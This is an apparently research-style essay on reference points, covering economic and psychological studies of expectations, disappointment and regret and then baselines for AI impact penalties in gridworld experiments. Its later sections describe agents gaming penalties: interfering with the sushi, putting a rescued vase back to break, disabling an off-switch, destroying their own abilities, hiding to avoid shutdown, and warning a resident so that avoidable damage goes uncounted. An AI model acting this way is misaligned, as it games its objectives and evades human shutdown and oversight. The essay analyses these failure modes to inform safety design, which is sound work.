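In their example, someone expects a gamble between \$0 and \$100 and gets \$50, which feels like a gain next to \$0 and a loss next to \$100. With even odds, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the gain–loss part is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 2 × 50 = −25, so getting the average of the gamble feels like a loss overall. Kőszegi and Rabin admit they know of no evidence on whether the disappointment about the \$100 outweighs the relief about the \$0.

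Kőszegi and Rabin contrast this with Robert Sugden's theory, which compares the \$50 only with what the gamble would have paid in the same circumstances. If a coin decided the gamble, the \$50 is simply a loss when the coin lands on the side that pays \$100, and a gain when it lands on the other. Sugden's comparison requires knowing how the coin fell, while Kőszegi and Rabin's requires only the odds the person had in mind, so Sugden's is much more like a counterfactual.

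The same formula gives a number for each way that the lunch might go. Count each minute of waiting as a loss of one point, and keep the same values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. The gain–loss part is then:

| The friend arrives | She went by his record (70% half an hour late, 30% on time) | She believed his message (certainly on time) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | +21 | 0 |
| 15 minutes late | +1.5 | −30 |
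| 30 minutes late | −18 | −60 |

For the middle row under his record, she gains 15 minutes compared with the likely half-hour wait and loses 15 compared with the possibility of no wait, so the result is 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 2 × 15 = 1.5. Every entry is exact, but the formula does not determine which column to use.

Kőszegi and Rabin choose by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own behaviour. If the friend really has a 70% chance of being late, the first column applies. This deals with Krakovna's worries about internal disagreement and about how hard expectations are to find out, since an observer who knows the odds can work out the baseline without asking anyone. But it does so by ignoring the part of the woman's mind that believed the message. If she was wrong about her friend, this baseline is what she should have expected,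 and she may feel let down by 60 points when the model predicts 18.

Even if expectations are rational, there may be two answers to what someone expected, because people's expectations of themselves can be self-fulfilling. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a shopper values a pair of shoes at \$100 and knows they cost \$120, with $\eta$ and $\lambda$ as before. If she expected to buy them, buying gives her 100 − 120 = −20. Not buying saves \$120 but loses her the shoes, and since losses count double, that gives 120 − 200 = −80. So she buys. If she expected not to buy, the \$120 is now a loss, so buying gives −20 + 100 − 240 = −160. Not buying gives 0, so she doesn't buy, and whichever expectation she holds turns out to be correct.

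Suppose the shop sells its last pair before she arrives. She loses 80 points of gain–loss utility if she had planned to buy, and none if she hadn't. Her tastes and the price are the same in both cases, so calculating her loss requires knowing her plan. Kőszegi and Rabin add the assumption that people choose the best plan they would actually carry out, which here is not to buy.

Kőszegi and Rabin leave the timing partly to judgement. In their model, the beliefs that count are those held between when the person first focuses on the decision and shortly before the outcome. Someone who finds out five minutes ahead that a long-awaited \$100 isn't coming will change her beliefs at once, they say, but will still feel the loss five minutes later. A shopper who has thought about the shoes for weeks also has a different reference point from one who first considers them on seeing them in the shop. Kőszegi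 and Rabin acknowledge that their model does not specify when the focusing begins. Under the model, the noon announcement of the theft would probably be too recent to matter if the thief struck five minutes later, but there is no rule for an hour or a day.

### Robbed every Friday

The double-parked van raised a more troubling objection than vagueness, which is that both formulas count an expected harm as no impact. This is harder to dismiss when the harm is a crime. If a man robs a shopkeeper of \$50 every Friday and by now she expects it, then under both formulas this Friday's robbery had no impact.

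Kahneman and Miller suggest that people do sometimes think this way. When a report of a crime takes the criminal's behaviour for granted, readers find it easier to imagine the victim acting differently, which may be one reason they blame victims. The shopkeeper's neighbours might well ask why she doesn't close early on Fridays. If so, the baseline describes a real habit of thought, though that doesn't help the shopkeeper.

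A better reply is that satisfaction in Kőszegi and Rabin's model has two parts, consumption utility and gain–loss feeling. The robbery causes no gain–loss feeling because she expected it, but it still lowers her consumption utility by \$50 every week. An expectation baseline measures how much worse things went than she expected, not how badly off she is.

Most of the missing impact also turns up earlier. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) let satisfaction depend on recent changes in beliefs about the future as well as the present. Suppose the shopkeeper expected no robberies, but on the first Friday she loses \$50 and realises that the man will be back for the other 51 weeks of the year. Her prospects fall by 50 + 51 × 50 = \$2,600 that day, and she learns nothing new from the later robberies. If she realises this gradually, the falls still add up to \$2,600.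 As long as later losses count as much as earlier ones, the changes in a forecast always add up to the difference between the first forecast and what finally happened. The changes in her expectations therefore include all the harm, provided that we start counting before the first robbery.

This doesn't help with her daughter, who grew up in the shop, takes it over, and has never known a Friday without him. She has always expected the robberies, so there was never a day when learning about them lowered her forecast. She still loses \$50 a week. To count that loss as something the man does to her, we have to compare her Fridays with ones on which he leaves her alone, either because she has a right to be left alone or because that is what would happen if he did nothing.

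## What do people compare an outcome with?

If the shopkeeper's daughter resents the Friday robberies, she may simply miss the money, or she may be comparing her Fridays with something other than what she expected. Psychologists and economists have studied such comparisons in experiments, often with small gambles, because the experimenter then knows what a player could expect and what else could have happened. The results support Shah's claim that expectations shape how people feel about an outcome. But people also react to prizes they missed and to what somebody else won, even when their own prospects stay the same.

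### An $8 win that felt like nothing

In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues showed students gambles as pie charts. A spinning pointer landed on an outcome, and the student rated the result from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). In the first experiment, 67 students played gambles that ended either with no money changing hands or with a win or loss of up to $56.70. Students rated a $56.70 win 36 on average when the chance of winning had been 94%, and 46 when it had been 9%. An unexpected win of $5.40 felt better than an expected win of $9.70.

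In the second experiment, 47 students played gambles in which neither outcome was zero. The same result could feel very different depending on the other possible outcome. These are average ratings for gambles with even odds, next to what the theory predicts from the researchers' own estimates:

| Result | What could have happened instead | Average rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $8 | Lose $32 | 26 | 22.8 |
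| Win $8 | Win $32 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Lose $8 | Lose $32 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Lose $8 | Win $32 | −26 | −25.4 |

Losing $8 felt slightly better than winning $8 if the loser had escaped a loss of $32 and the winner had missed a win of $32. Decision affect theory gives the rating as

$$R = b + k\,\big[\,u_a + (1 - s_a)\, g(u_a - u_b)\,\big]$$

Here $u_a$ is the value of what the person got, $u_b$ is the value of what they missed, and $s_a$ is how likely they thought $a$ was. The function $g$ turns the difference between the two outcomes into elation or disappointment, while $k$ and $b$ convert the total to the rating scale. For the second experiment, the researchers estimated $g$ at 29 for the better outcome and −41 for the worse one. An $8 win was worth 16.54 units, $k$ was 0.71 and $b$ was 0.72. The prediction for the second row is therefore 0.72 + 0.71 × (16.54 − 0.5 × 41) = −2.1.

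The theory combines an expectation and an imagined alternative, which are hard to separate in a gamble with two outcomes. If $g$ left the difference unchanged, the second term in the brackets would be $(1 - s_a)(u_a - u_b)$, which equals the prediction error (what the person got minus what they expected on average). So the shape of $g$ distinguishes the two ideas here.

A prediction error grows with the size of the missed prize, but in the second experiment people's feelings hardly depended on that size. They felt elated if they got the better outcome and disappointed if they got the worse one. In the first experiment, the size of the missed prize did affect how people felt when they got nothing. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people who get nothing may pay more attention to what they missed.

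The odds also had less effect than a theory based on surprise might suggest. In gambles between winning and losing $32, the average rating of a win rose only from 32 to 38 as the chance of winning fell from 80% to 20%. By comparison, changing the alternative moved the rating of an $8 win by 26 points. Although the odds were drawn on the screen, people's ratings were best explained by different expectations, in which a 20% chance counted as 33% and an 80% chance as 64%.

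### Happiness over a run of gambles

Mellers and colleagues asked about one result at a time. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked a more general question, "How happy are you right now?", after every two or three gambles. Their first 26 participants lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. The researchers modelled happiness after trial $t$ as

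$$H_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-j} \big( w_1\, CR_j + w_2\, EV_j + w_3\, RPE_j \big)$$

$CR_j$ is the certain amount if the person chose it on trial $j$. If they chose the gamble, $EV_j$ is its expected value and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, the prize minus that expected value. $\gamma$ measures how quickly the effect of past trials fades. Its average was 0.61, so a £1 win five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a £1 win just now.

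If $w_2$ and $w_3$ were equal, happiness would depend only on what people won, because the expected value and the prediction error add up to the prize. Rutledge and colleagues found that both weights were positive but that $w_2$ was smaller, so high expectations reduced the pleasure of a given prize. In a made-up example with weights of 4 and 6 points per pound, a £3 win at even odds adds 4 × 1.5 + 6 × 1.5 = 15 points. If the chance of winning was 90%, the same £3 adds 4 × 2.7 + 6 × 0.3 = 12.6 points. The less expected win feels better, but most of the pleasure in both cases comes from the £3 itself.

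The model explained an average of 47% of the variation in each person's ratings. People ended the session with more money than they started with, but their happiness didn't rise. In a second experiment, 22 people could see their total earnings at all times, and their happiness still followed recent expectations and prediction errors.

A third experiment, with 21 people, hid the results of about half the gambles. A gamble with a high expected value made people happier even if they never learned whether they had won. When they saw the result, a higher expected value reduced their happiness. The prediction-error model explained 43% of the variation in happiness for the median person. A version that used the size of the prize instead of the prediction error explained 39%, so accounting for expectations improved the fit only modestly.

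Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task in a smartphone app, and its 18,420 unpaid players showed the same pattern. The preregistered replication *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) mostly confirmed the results, according to the FORRT database.

Later findings differ on which expectation matters. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which players had to learn how often each option won, and the size of the prize was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed the surprise of winning or losing, which players could use to learn their chances, rather than the reward prediction error, which also depends on the size of the prize. This partly fits Turner's account, since learning that an option wins more often improves a player's prospects.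 But a bigger prize also leaves the player better off, so on his account it should have affected happiness too.

The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* re-examines a study of a perceptual task. In the original study, people felt better when they expected easy trials and when trials were easy, but not when trials were easier than expected. The new version measured surprise against what people expected of a single trial and also against what they expected of a whole block of trials. With both measures included, only prediction errors affected feelings. So whether expectations seem to explain how people feel can depend on which expectations the researcher measures. Similarly, someone who asks what a commuter expected has to choose between her expectations of this morning's drive and of her drives in general.

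Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025) discuss a further problem with reported feelings in *Emotion and prediction errors*. In the work they comment on, rewards and reward prediction errors both helped to predict what people did next. When emotions replaced rewards, emotions helped to predict behavior, but emotion prediction errors did not. One possible reason is that people's reported feelings already reflect their expectations. If so, a researcher who measures a feeling and then subtracts an expectation may be counting the expectation twice.

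### Waiting for a grade

Laboratory experiments involving a few pounds may not show how people react to events they care about. William Villano, Aaron Heller and colleagues followed 249 students through a semester of introductory psychology at the University of Miami. An hour or two after each midterm exam, the students predicted their grades by text message. Once they saw their actual grades, they answered a short mood questionnaire every 45 minutes for about eight hours.

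The researchers chose their model using data from 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156. In the second group, the estimated effect of the prediction error on positive feelings was 3.10, with a standard error of 0.43. The estimated effect of the grade itself was 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero. For negative feelings, the estimated effects were −2.69 for the prediction error and −0.69 for the grade, so a poor grade made students feel somewhat worse even if they had expected it.

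The effect of a prediction error on positive feelings halved in a little over six hours, while its effect on negative feelings took more than eight hours to halve. Otto, one of the researchers, said in the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) that he was surprised by how long the negative feelings lasted.

This is probably the best evidence for Shah's view. The grades mattered to the students, and the students recorded their expectations in advance, so hindsight bias couldn't change them. But the expectations weren't randomly assigned, and students who predict low grades may differ from confident ones in other ways that affect how they feel afterwards.

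It also matters when researchers measure expectations and feelings. Suppose a student expects a B all term, finds the exam terrible, predicts a D on the way out, and gets a D. Her prediction error is zero, but she got the bad news in the exam room, a week before the researchers began to measure how she felt about her grade.

### Working up to seven euros

If people foresee disappointment, they should also act to avoid it. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Reference Points and Effort Provision* by paying students at the University of Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones. Each correct table added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and students could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two closed envelopes, which they opened only after they had stopped working. One envelope promised their accumulated earnings and the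 other a fixed payment. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

A standard economic model says that the size of the fixed payment shouldn't matter. Another table is worth 10 cents on average, because the student has an even chance of receiving the 20 cents. The Kőszegi–Rabin model gives a different answer, because whichever payment a student receives, she compares it with the one she might have received. While her earnings are below the fixed payment, the value of another table is

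$$\frac{w}{2} + \frac{w}{4}\,\eta(\lambda - 1)$$

where $w$ is the 20 cents. Above the fixed payment, the plus becomes a minus. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$ as before, another table is worth 15 cents until her earnings reach the fixed payment and 5 cents after that. She therefore has a good reason to stop when the two are equal, because she then can't be disappointed by either envelope.

Students with the €3 card stopped at €7.37 on average, and those with the €7 card at €9.22. In the first group, 15% stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7% of the second group. In the second group, 16.7% stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3% of the first. The amount on the card was the most common stopping point in each group, although most students stopped at other amounts.

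Students might have stopped at the number on the card simply because they had just read it. To check, Abeler and colleagues gave 60 more students cards reading "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". Stopping at €3 still made the payments equal, but no card showed the number 3, and 13.3% stopped there. Another 60 students could receive either their earnings or their earnings plus €3. They read the number 3 as often as the original group, but stopping at €3 no longer protected them from disappointment, and only 3.3% stopped there.

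These controls rule out the number itself as the explanation, but they don't show whether students compare their payment with what they expected or with an imagined alternative. A student who opens an envelope and finds the smaller payment has received less than she might have expected, and she knows she would have received the larger one if she had picked the other envelope. Either thought would give her a reason to keep the payments equal.

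Other experiments have tried to isolate the effect of expectations. People given either a mug or a pen are often reluctant to swap it for the other, which economists call the endowment effect. The Kőszegi–Rabin model can explain this, because someone who expects to keep a mug would experience giving it up as a loss. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested that explanation by treating a mug and a pen alike except in how likely each participant was to end up with each one.

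Laboratory tests of the model have had mixed results. Heffetz (2021), in *Are reference points merely lagged beliefs over probabilities?*, investigated whether beliefs have to sink in before they affect behaviour, by taking designs that had previously failed to support the model and adding ways to help the probabilities sink in. If his hypothesis is right, knowing what someone believed and when isn't enough to tell what they will compare an outcome with. The commuter who heard about the jam on the radio may have known about it for an hour and still feel let down when she reaches it, because the news hadn't sunk in.

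### The road she didn't take

Regret and disappointment involve different comparisons. In the theories that Mellers and colleagues build on, people feel disappointment when they learn that the same choice would have turned out better if the world had been different, and regret when they learn that a different choice would have turned out better in the world as it was.

Suppose the commuter can take the motorway, which takes 30 minutes if it is clear and 75 if it is jammed, or a back road, which takes 40. She chooses the motorway and it is jammed. She is disappointed because she would have arrived 45 minutes sooner if the motorway had been clear. She also regrets her choice, because the back road would have saved her 35 minutes. If she then hears that a flood had closed the back road all morning, she no longer has reason to regret her choice, but she is just as disappointed by the jam.

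The counterfactuals that Krakovna and Shah discussed change what one agent did and leave the rest of the world alone. Regret involves a comparison with the same kind of counterfactual, so people who feel regret can evidently make that comparison and care about the result.

*Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* reports physical evidence of both. The corrugator, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown, responded more strongly when people saw that they had done badly in a gamble. When they then saw what they could have had, it responded more strongly the better that other outcome was. At this second stage, the estimated effects of the money people got and the money they missed were both about 0.01%, in opposite directions, so its response roughly followed the difference between the two amounts. The muscle used to smile showed no such pattern.

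This challenges the idea that people only feel an impact when their prospects change. By the second stage, the players already knew how much they had won, and seeing the other outcome didn't change that amount. The temporal-difference error should therefore be zero, unless the missed outcome taught them something useful for later gambles. Yet their faces still responded when they saw it. A frown is only a rough sign of how someone feels, but the result fits the common experience of wishing one had chosen differently.

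People may also judge a gamble against a safe option they turned down. In *Reference-Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) studied choices between a sure thing and a gamble, and took the less risky option as the reference point. Someone who turns down a certain £20 and wins £10 then counts as having lost £10, whatever the odds were. Mellers and Yin assumed this reference point, so even researchers who measure feelings directly have to decide what people compare their results with.

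### Silver and bronze

The best-known example of an imagined alternative comes from Victoria Medvec, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich's study of medallists' reactions at the 1992 Summer Olympics. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* reports that the bronze medallists were happier than the silver medallists. The usual explanation is that silver medallists think about how they almost won gold, while bronze medallists think about how they almost missed a medal.

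But expectations could produce the same result, as Peter McGraw, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock argued in 2005. Suppose an athlete values gold at 100 points, silver at 80, bronze at 60 and no medal at 0. A favourite with a 70% chance of gold and a 30% chance of silver expects 94 points on average, so silver is 14 points worse than she expected. An outsider with a 20% chance of bronze and an 80% chance of no medal expects 12 points on average, so bronze is 48 points better than she expected. If silver medallists are more often favourites who fell short, and bronze medallists are more often outsiders who did well, expectations could explain the result without anyone imagining a different medal.

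An outsider who wins silver would be a better test. If her chances were 10% for silver and 90% for nothing, her prospects were worth 8 points, so silver is 72 points better than expected. If people instead compare their result with the medal they just missed, she should feel the same as the favourite, because both were 20 points away from gold. Both explanations can be true, as in decision affect theory, and she may be thrilled with silver but still regret missing gold.

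The order of events can matter too. In judo, a silver medallist has just lost the final, while a bronze medallist has just won a match. Their expressions in a photograph taken a minute later may reflect that last match more than any thought about medals.

### Whose doing was it?

The gambling experiments test whether people compare an outcome with their overall forecast, which is the previous-state baseline. They don't test Shah's expected-behaviour baseline, because that applies only when someone else has acted, and in these experiments a pointer, a computer or an envelope decided the result.

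In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that a person's happiness also depended on what a partner won. People were less happy on average when the winnings were unequal, whether they had received more or less than their partner. A partner's prize doesn't change what a player expected to win or what she won, so a forecast of her own winnings leaves this comparison out.

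*Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* describes two studies that also varied whether the participant or the partner made the decision that determined the rewards. The participant's own reward accounted for 16% of the variation in happiness in the first study and 20% in the second, while the partner's reward accounted for 5% and 6%. This design makes it possible to test whether the same reward feels different depending on whose decision produced it, which is closer to the question Krakovna and Shah were discussing.

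Even so, happiness isn't the same as a judgement about what caused something, and neither is quite the same as "impact". The van that double-parks every morning shows why the difference matters. Here is what the commuter might plausibly say on an ordinary day:

| Question | Likely comparison | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about this morning's drive? | What she expected | Much the same as usual |
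| Why did it take 30 minutes and not 20? | The same street without the van | Because of the van |
| How much impact does the van have on you? | Either | Little this morning, or ten minutes a day |

Shah's claim concerns the third question, because he was predicting what people would call impactful. The experiments on feelings are relevant to that question only if people answer it by consulting their feelings. People may instead work out what caused the delay.

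Researchers could test this with the delivery robot. Suppose two residents each lose a vase because the robot left the front door open. One knows that it always leaves the door open, and the other has only seen it close the door. Under Krakovna's initial inaction baseline, the robot's impact is one broken vase in both houses. Under Shah's baseline, it is zero in the first house and one vase in the second. The researchers could describe one of these houses to each of several hundred people and ask how upset they would be, whether the robot caused the damage, and how much impact it had. If people said they would be more upset in the second house but rated the impact equally in both, Shah's baseline would match how upset people feel, while Krakovna's would match what they mean by "impact".

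## What must a baseline satisfy to be used in a penalty?

A penalty has to be a number, and the agent needs one at every step. A resident asked how much impact her delivery robot had today can be less exact, and either "hardly any" or "that depends what you mean" may be a good answer. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent attempted a 20-step task 10,000 times, which means about 200,000 penalties. Nobody could check whether the baseline made sense in each case.

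The agent also looks for whatever gives the highest total, so it tends to find the odd cases where a baseline makes the penalty wrong, even if they are few enough for a person to ignore. Krakovna told AXRP about a test that rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. In the first version, the agent kept putting the vase back on and taking it off again, so she changed the test so that it couldn't catch up with the vase. The flaw was in the reward, but an agent can exploit a flaw in a baseline in the same way.

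### Taking the sushi away

Interference means departing from the default course of action for some purpose other than the task. In the sushi example, an agent that loses points whenever options disappear has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the person at the end eats it, because nobody can do anything with it after that.

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give a formal test. Remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward that is supposed to keep its impact low. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy $\pi$ then does better than the baseline policy $\pi'$:

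$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the total discounted reward from the starting state $s_0$. An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by acting.

Their simplest example has two states, which we can think of as "sushi on the belt" and "sushi eaten". Doing nothing leads from the first to the second, and there is no way back. The agent earns a reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task, which requires the sushi with probability $F_0$ and an empty belt with probability $F_1$. If it holds the sushi back, it can still do either task, though it would need an extra step to clear the belt. Interfering therefore pays whenever

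$$F_0 > (1 - \gamma) F_1$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the empty-belt task is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

Adding a baseline removes this incentive. The agent gets credit for a future task only if an imaginary reference agent, which has done nothing so far, could complete it too, so it gets no credit for saving sushi that would otherwise be gone. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline removes the incentive in any environment without chance events. In their sushi test, the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the other tests, which measured ordinary side effects, the results were the same with and without the baseline.

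### Putting the vase back

An agent can also lower the penalty by offsetting, which means undoing its own work. In the belt example, the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken under the initial inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation on every later step. The agent can lower this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

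Suppose the task lasts 20 steps, the reward is 50 points, and the vase would break on step 5 if the agent did nothing. The penalty is 2 points for each step on which the vase's condition differs from the baseline.

| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off the belt and leaves it on the floor | 50 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 18 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back, so that it breaks on step 8 | 50 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 44 |

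The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this problem because it counts the rescue only once. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safely on the floor, so breaking it would add another penalty.

### What the gridworlds tested

Experiments in 2018 and 2019 made the stepwise baseline look like the best choice. In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and a simpler measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline state.

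In the sushi test, relative reachability and attainable utility failed with the starting-state baseline and passed with both inaction baselines. The simpler measure passed with every baseline, but with the starting-state baseline it passed only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect what the agent did.

In the vase test, every deviation measure passed under the starting-state and stepwise baselines, but most failed under initial inaction. The clear exceptions were versions that ignored reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset. In a third test, where an agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner, the result depended on the deviation measure and not on the baseline.

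Turner and colleagues ran five tests, each with a different requirement for the agent: not to push a crate into a corner, not to bump into a person, not to disable its own off-switch, to rescue a vase without then putting it back, and to leave alone a pallet moving towards a person. "AUP" in the table stands for attainable utility preservation.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
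|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
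| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch test shows why rollouts matter. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it shut down. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is worth 1 point for every step it stays on, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so comparing doing nothing with disabling the switch gives a difference of only 1 point. Rollouts compare staying on with shutting down, so the penalty is far larger.

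The two teams got different results with the starting-state baseline. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In those by Turner and colleagues, the agent with the starting-state baseline disabled it. The teams calculated their penalties differently, and a result that changes with such details is weak evidence about baselines in general.

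These tests also included no task that required the agent to start a process it should then stop.

### The open door and the red light

In Krakovna's door example, a robot has to open the door to get to the store but should then close it to protect a vase from the wind. Suppose the errand is worth 10 points, closing the door subtracts half a point for lost time, a broken vase subtracts 4 points, and only losses count towards the penalty.

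| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot has already lost 4 points by opening the door and can't regain them, so closing it only wastes time. If the penalty counted gains as well as losses, the robot would lose another 4 points for closing the door, because by then the vase breaks by default and closing the door would prevent that.

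The red light has the same structure, with accelerating in place of opening the door and braking in place of closing it.

Closing the door is a form of offsetting too, since the robot undoes what it did a moment earlier. Krakovna, posting as Vika, therefore argues that offsetting is bad only when it undoes something that the task was meant to achieve. Saving the vase from the belt was the whole point of that task, but an open door is just a by-product of going to the store. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting. The examples come out as follows, with a deviation measure that counts the changes in question:

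| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Door | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it away | Keeps it safe | Closes it | Stops |
| Initial inaction | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break | Closes it | Stops |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves it alone | Keeps it safe | Leaves it open | Drives through |

### Krakovna's repair

Krakovna proposes keeping the initial inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the belt example, the designer would reward the agent for every step the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. With 5 points per step and the same penalty as before, leaving the vase on the floor is worth 100 − 32 = 68 points. Putting it back on the belt is worth 35 − 6 = 29, and doing nothing is worth 20.

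This works only if the reward is large enough compared with the penalty. At 1 point per step, keeping the vase safe is worth 20 − 32 = −12 points, putting it back is worth 1, and doing nothing is worth 4. The agent would no longer break a vase it had rescued, but only because it wouldn't rescue the vase at all.

Krakovna thinks it is reasonable to rely on the reward for this, since a designer has to say what the task should achieve anyway. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that this was feasible for ambitious tasks. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, everything that cured patients go on to do may count as a deviation under the initial inaction baseline, and the designer can't list all of it in the reward. Krakovna said she wasn't sure how to handle such effects and that some information about human preferences might be necessary.

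Her alternative is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent receives a reward. Once the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the baseline restarts with the vase on the floor, so the agent has nothing to offset. But the robot may reach the store before the wind has broken anything, and the restarted baseline would then include the open door. To catch such delayed effects, she adds inaction rollouts at each restart. She also assumes that rewards are rare. If the designer gave the robot a small reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open, much as it does under stepwise inaction.

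The initial inaction baseline depends on the time as well as the state. In the belt example, a vase on the floor matches the baseline on step 3 but not on step 10. This is another problem because standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the reward. Krakovna suggests either picking one state at random from the inaction sequence and using it throughout, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing.

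### An agent that limits itself

Stuart Armstrong objected that impact penalties can make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later.

In a simplified version of his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which it has no other reason to do. If the red button is $n$ steps away, the robot's ability to press it is worth $0.9^n$. Suppose the route to the blue button starts seven steps from the red one, passes within two steps of it, and ends seven steps away. The robot's ability rises from 0.478 to 0.81 and falls back, so the total penalty is 2 × 0.332 = 0.66. If the robot first makes itself permanently unable to press the red button, it incurs a single penalty of 0.478. It can then go anywhere without further penalty, because its ability stays at zero.

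So a penalty that is supposed to preserve the robot's abilities gives it a reason to destroy one. Armstrong first raised this objection against the stepwise baseline, but in a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he concluded that restarting the baseline at every step was not the cause. The problem arises because attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change its penalty by changing what it is able to do. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same problem when combined with such a measure.

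A penalty on physical quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent could do next. Armstrong cautions that if a robot jams its own wheels, we can describe it either as having fewer actions or as being in a state where some actions do nothing. Under the second description, the robot is formally time-consistent, but it still can't move. Choosing a different baseline therefore doesn't answer his objection.

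### What happens by default, or what should happen?

Krakovna and colleagues noticed another problem with using "do nothing" as the baseline in a moving car. On a winding road, the car will crash if nobody steers it. An agent that spills coffee on the seats then incurs no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway. They suggested "follow the road" as a better baseline, but said such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

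Turner also thought that the driving case called for improving the inaction policy rather than abandoning the stepwise baseline. He suggested training a "dumber" policy to use in place of the no-op. The penalty would then allow the agent to improve on that policy's behaviour without straying far from it.

A reader of Krakovna's post, adamShimi, wanted to judge the baseline itself. He wrote that the agent ought to change a terrible default outcome and should be penalized for changing a good one. Krakovna, commenting as Vika, replied that the baseline is there to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Saying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

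Yet Turner described his own simple policy as a way to encode "what should happen normally". A car has to act to stay in its lane, so the driving case seems to require someone to judge how a car should normally behave. That is a much more modest judgement than deciding what outcome would be best.

In the same discussion, Armstrong argued that the red-light example shows the need for a richer description of the world, because killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly away is fine. Krakovna thought that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian's death count for much more.

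adamShimi also suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one. Killing someone is a bigger change than braking, so the car would brake. Turner liked this idea but thought that it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent has five auxiliary goals and can expect to earn 10 points on each. If people are about to switch it off, letting them do so changes its prospects by 50 points, while hiding in a cupboard changes them hardly at all. Under an inaction baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the 50-point penalty for hiding, because it would have shut down if it had done nothing.

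### A penalty for surprises

Shah offered his expected-behaviour baseline to describe what people find impactful, not for use in a penalty. Putting it into a penalty shows how different the two purposes are.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that is worth 3 points but breaks a resident's vase, which counts as a loss of 4. If she expects the robot to be careful, it loses a point overall by taking the shortcut. But if the robot first tells her it will break the vase, and she believes it, the breakage no longer counts as a loss because she now expects it. The warning might be useful to her if she has time to move the vase. If she doesn't, the robot has gained 3 points by warning her about damage it could have avoided.

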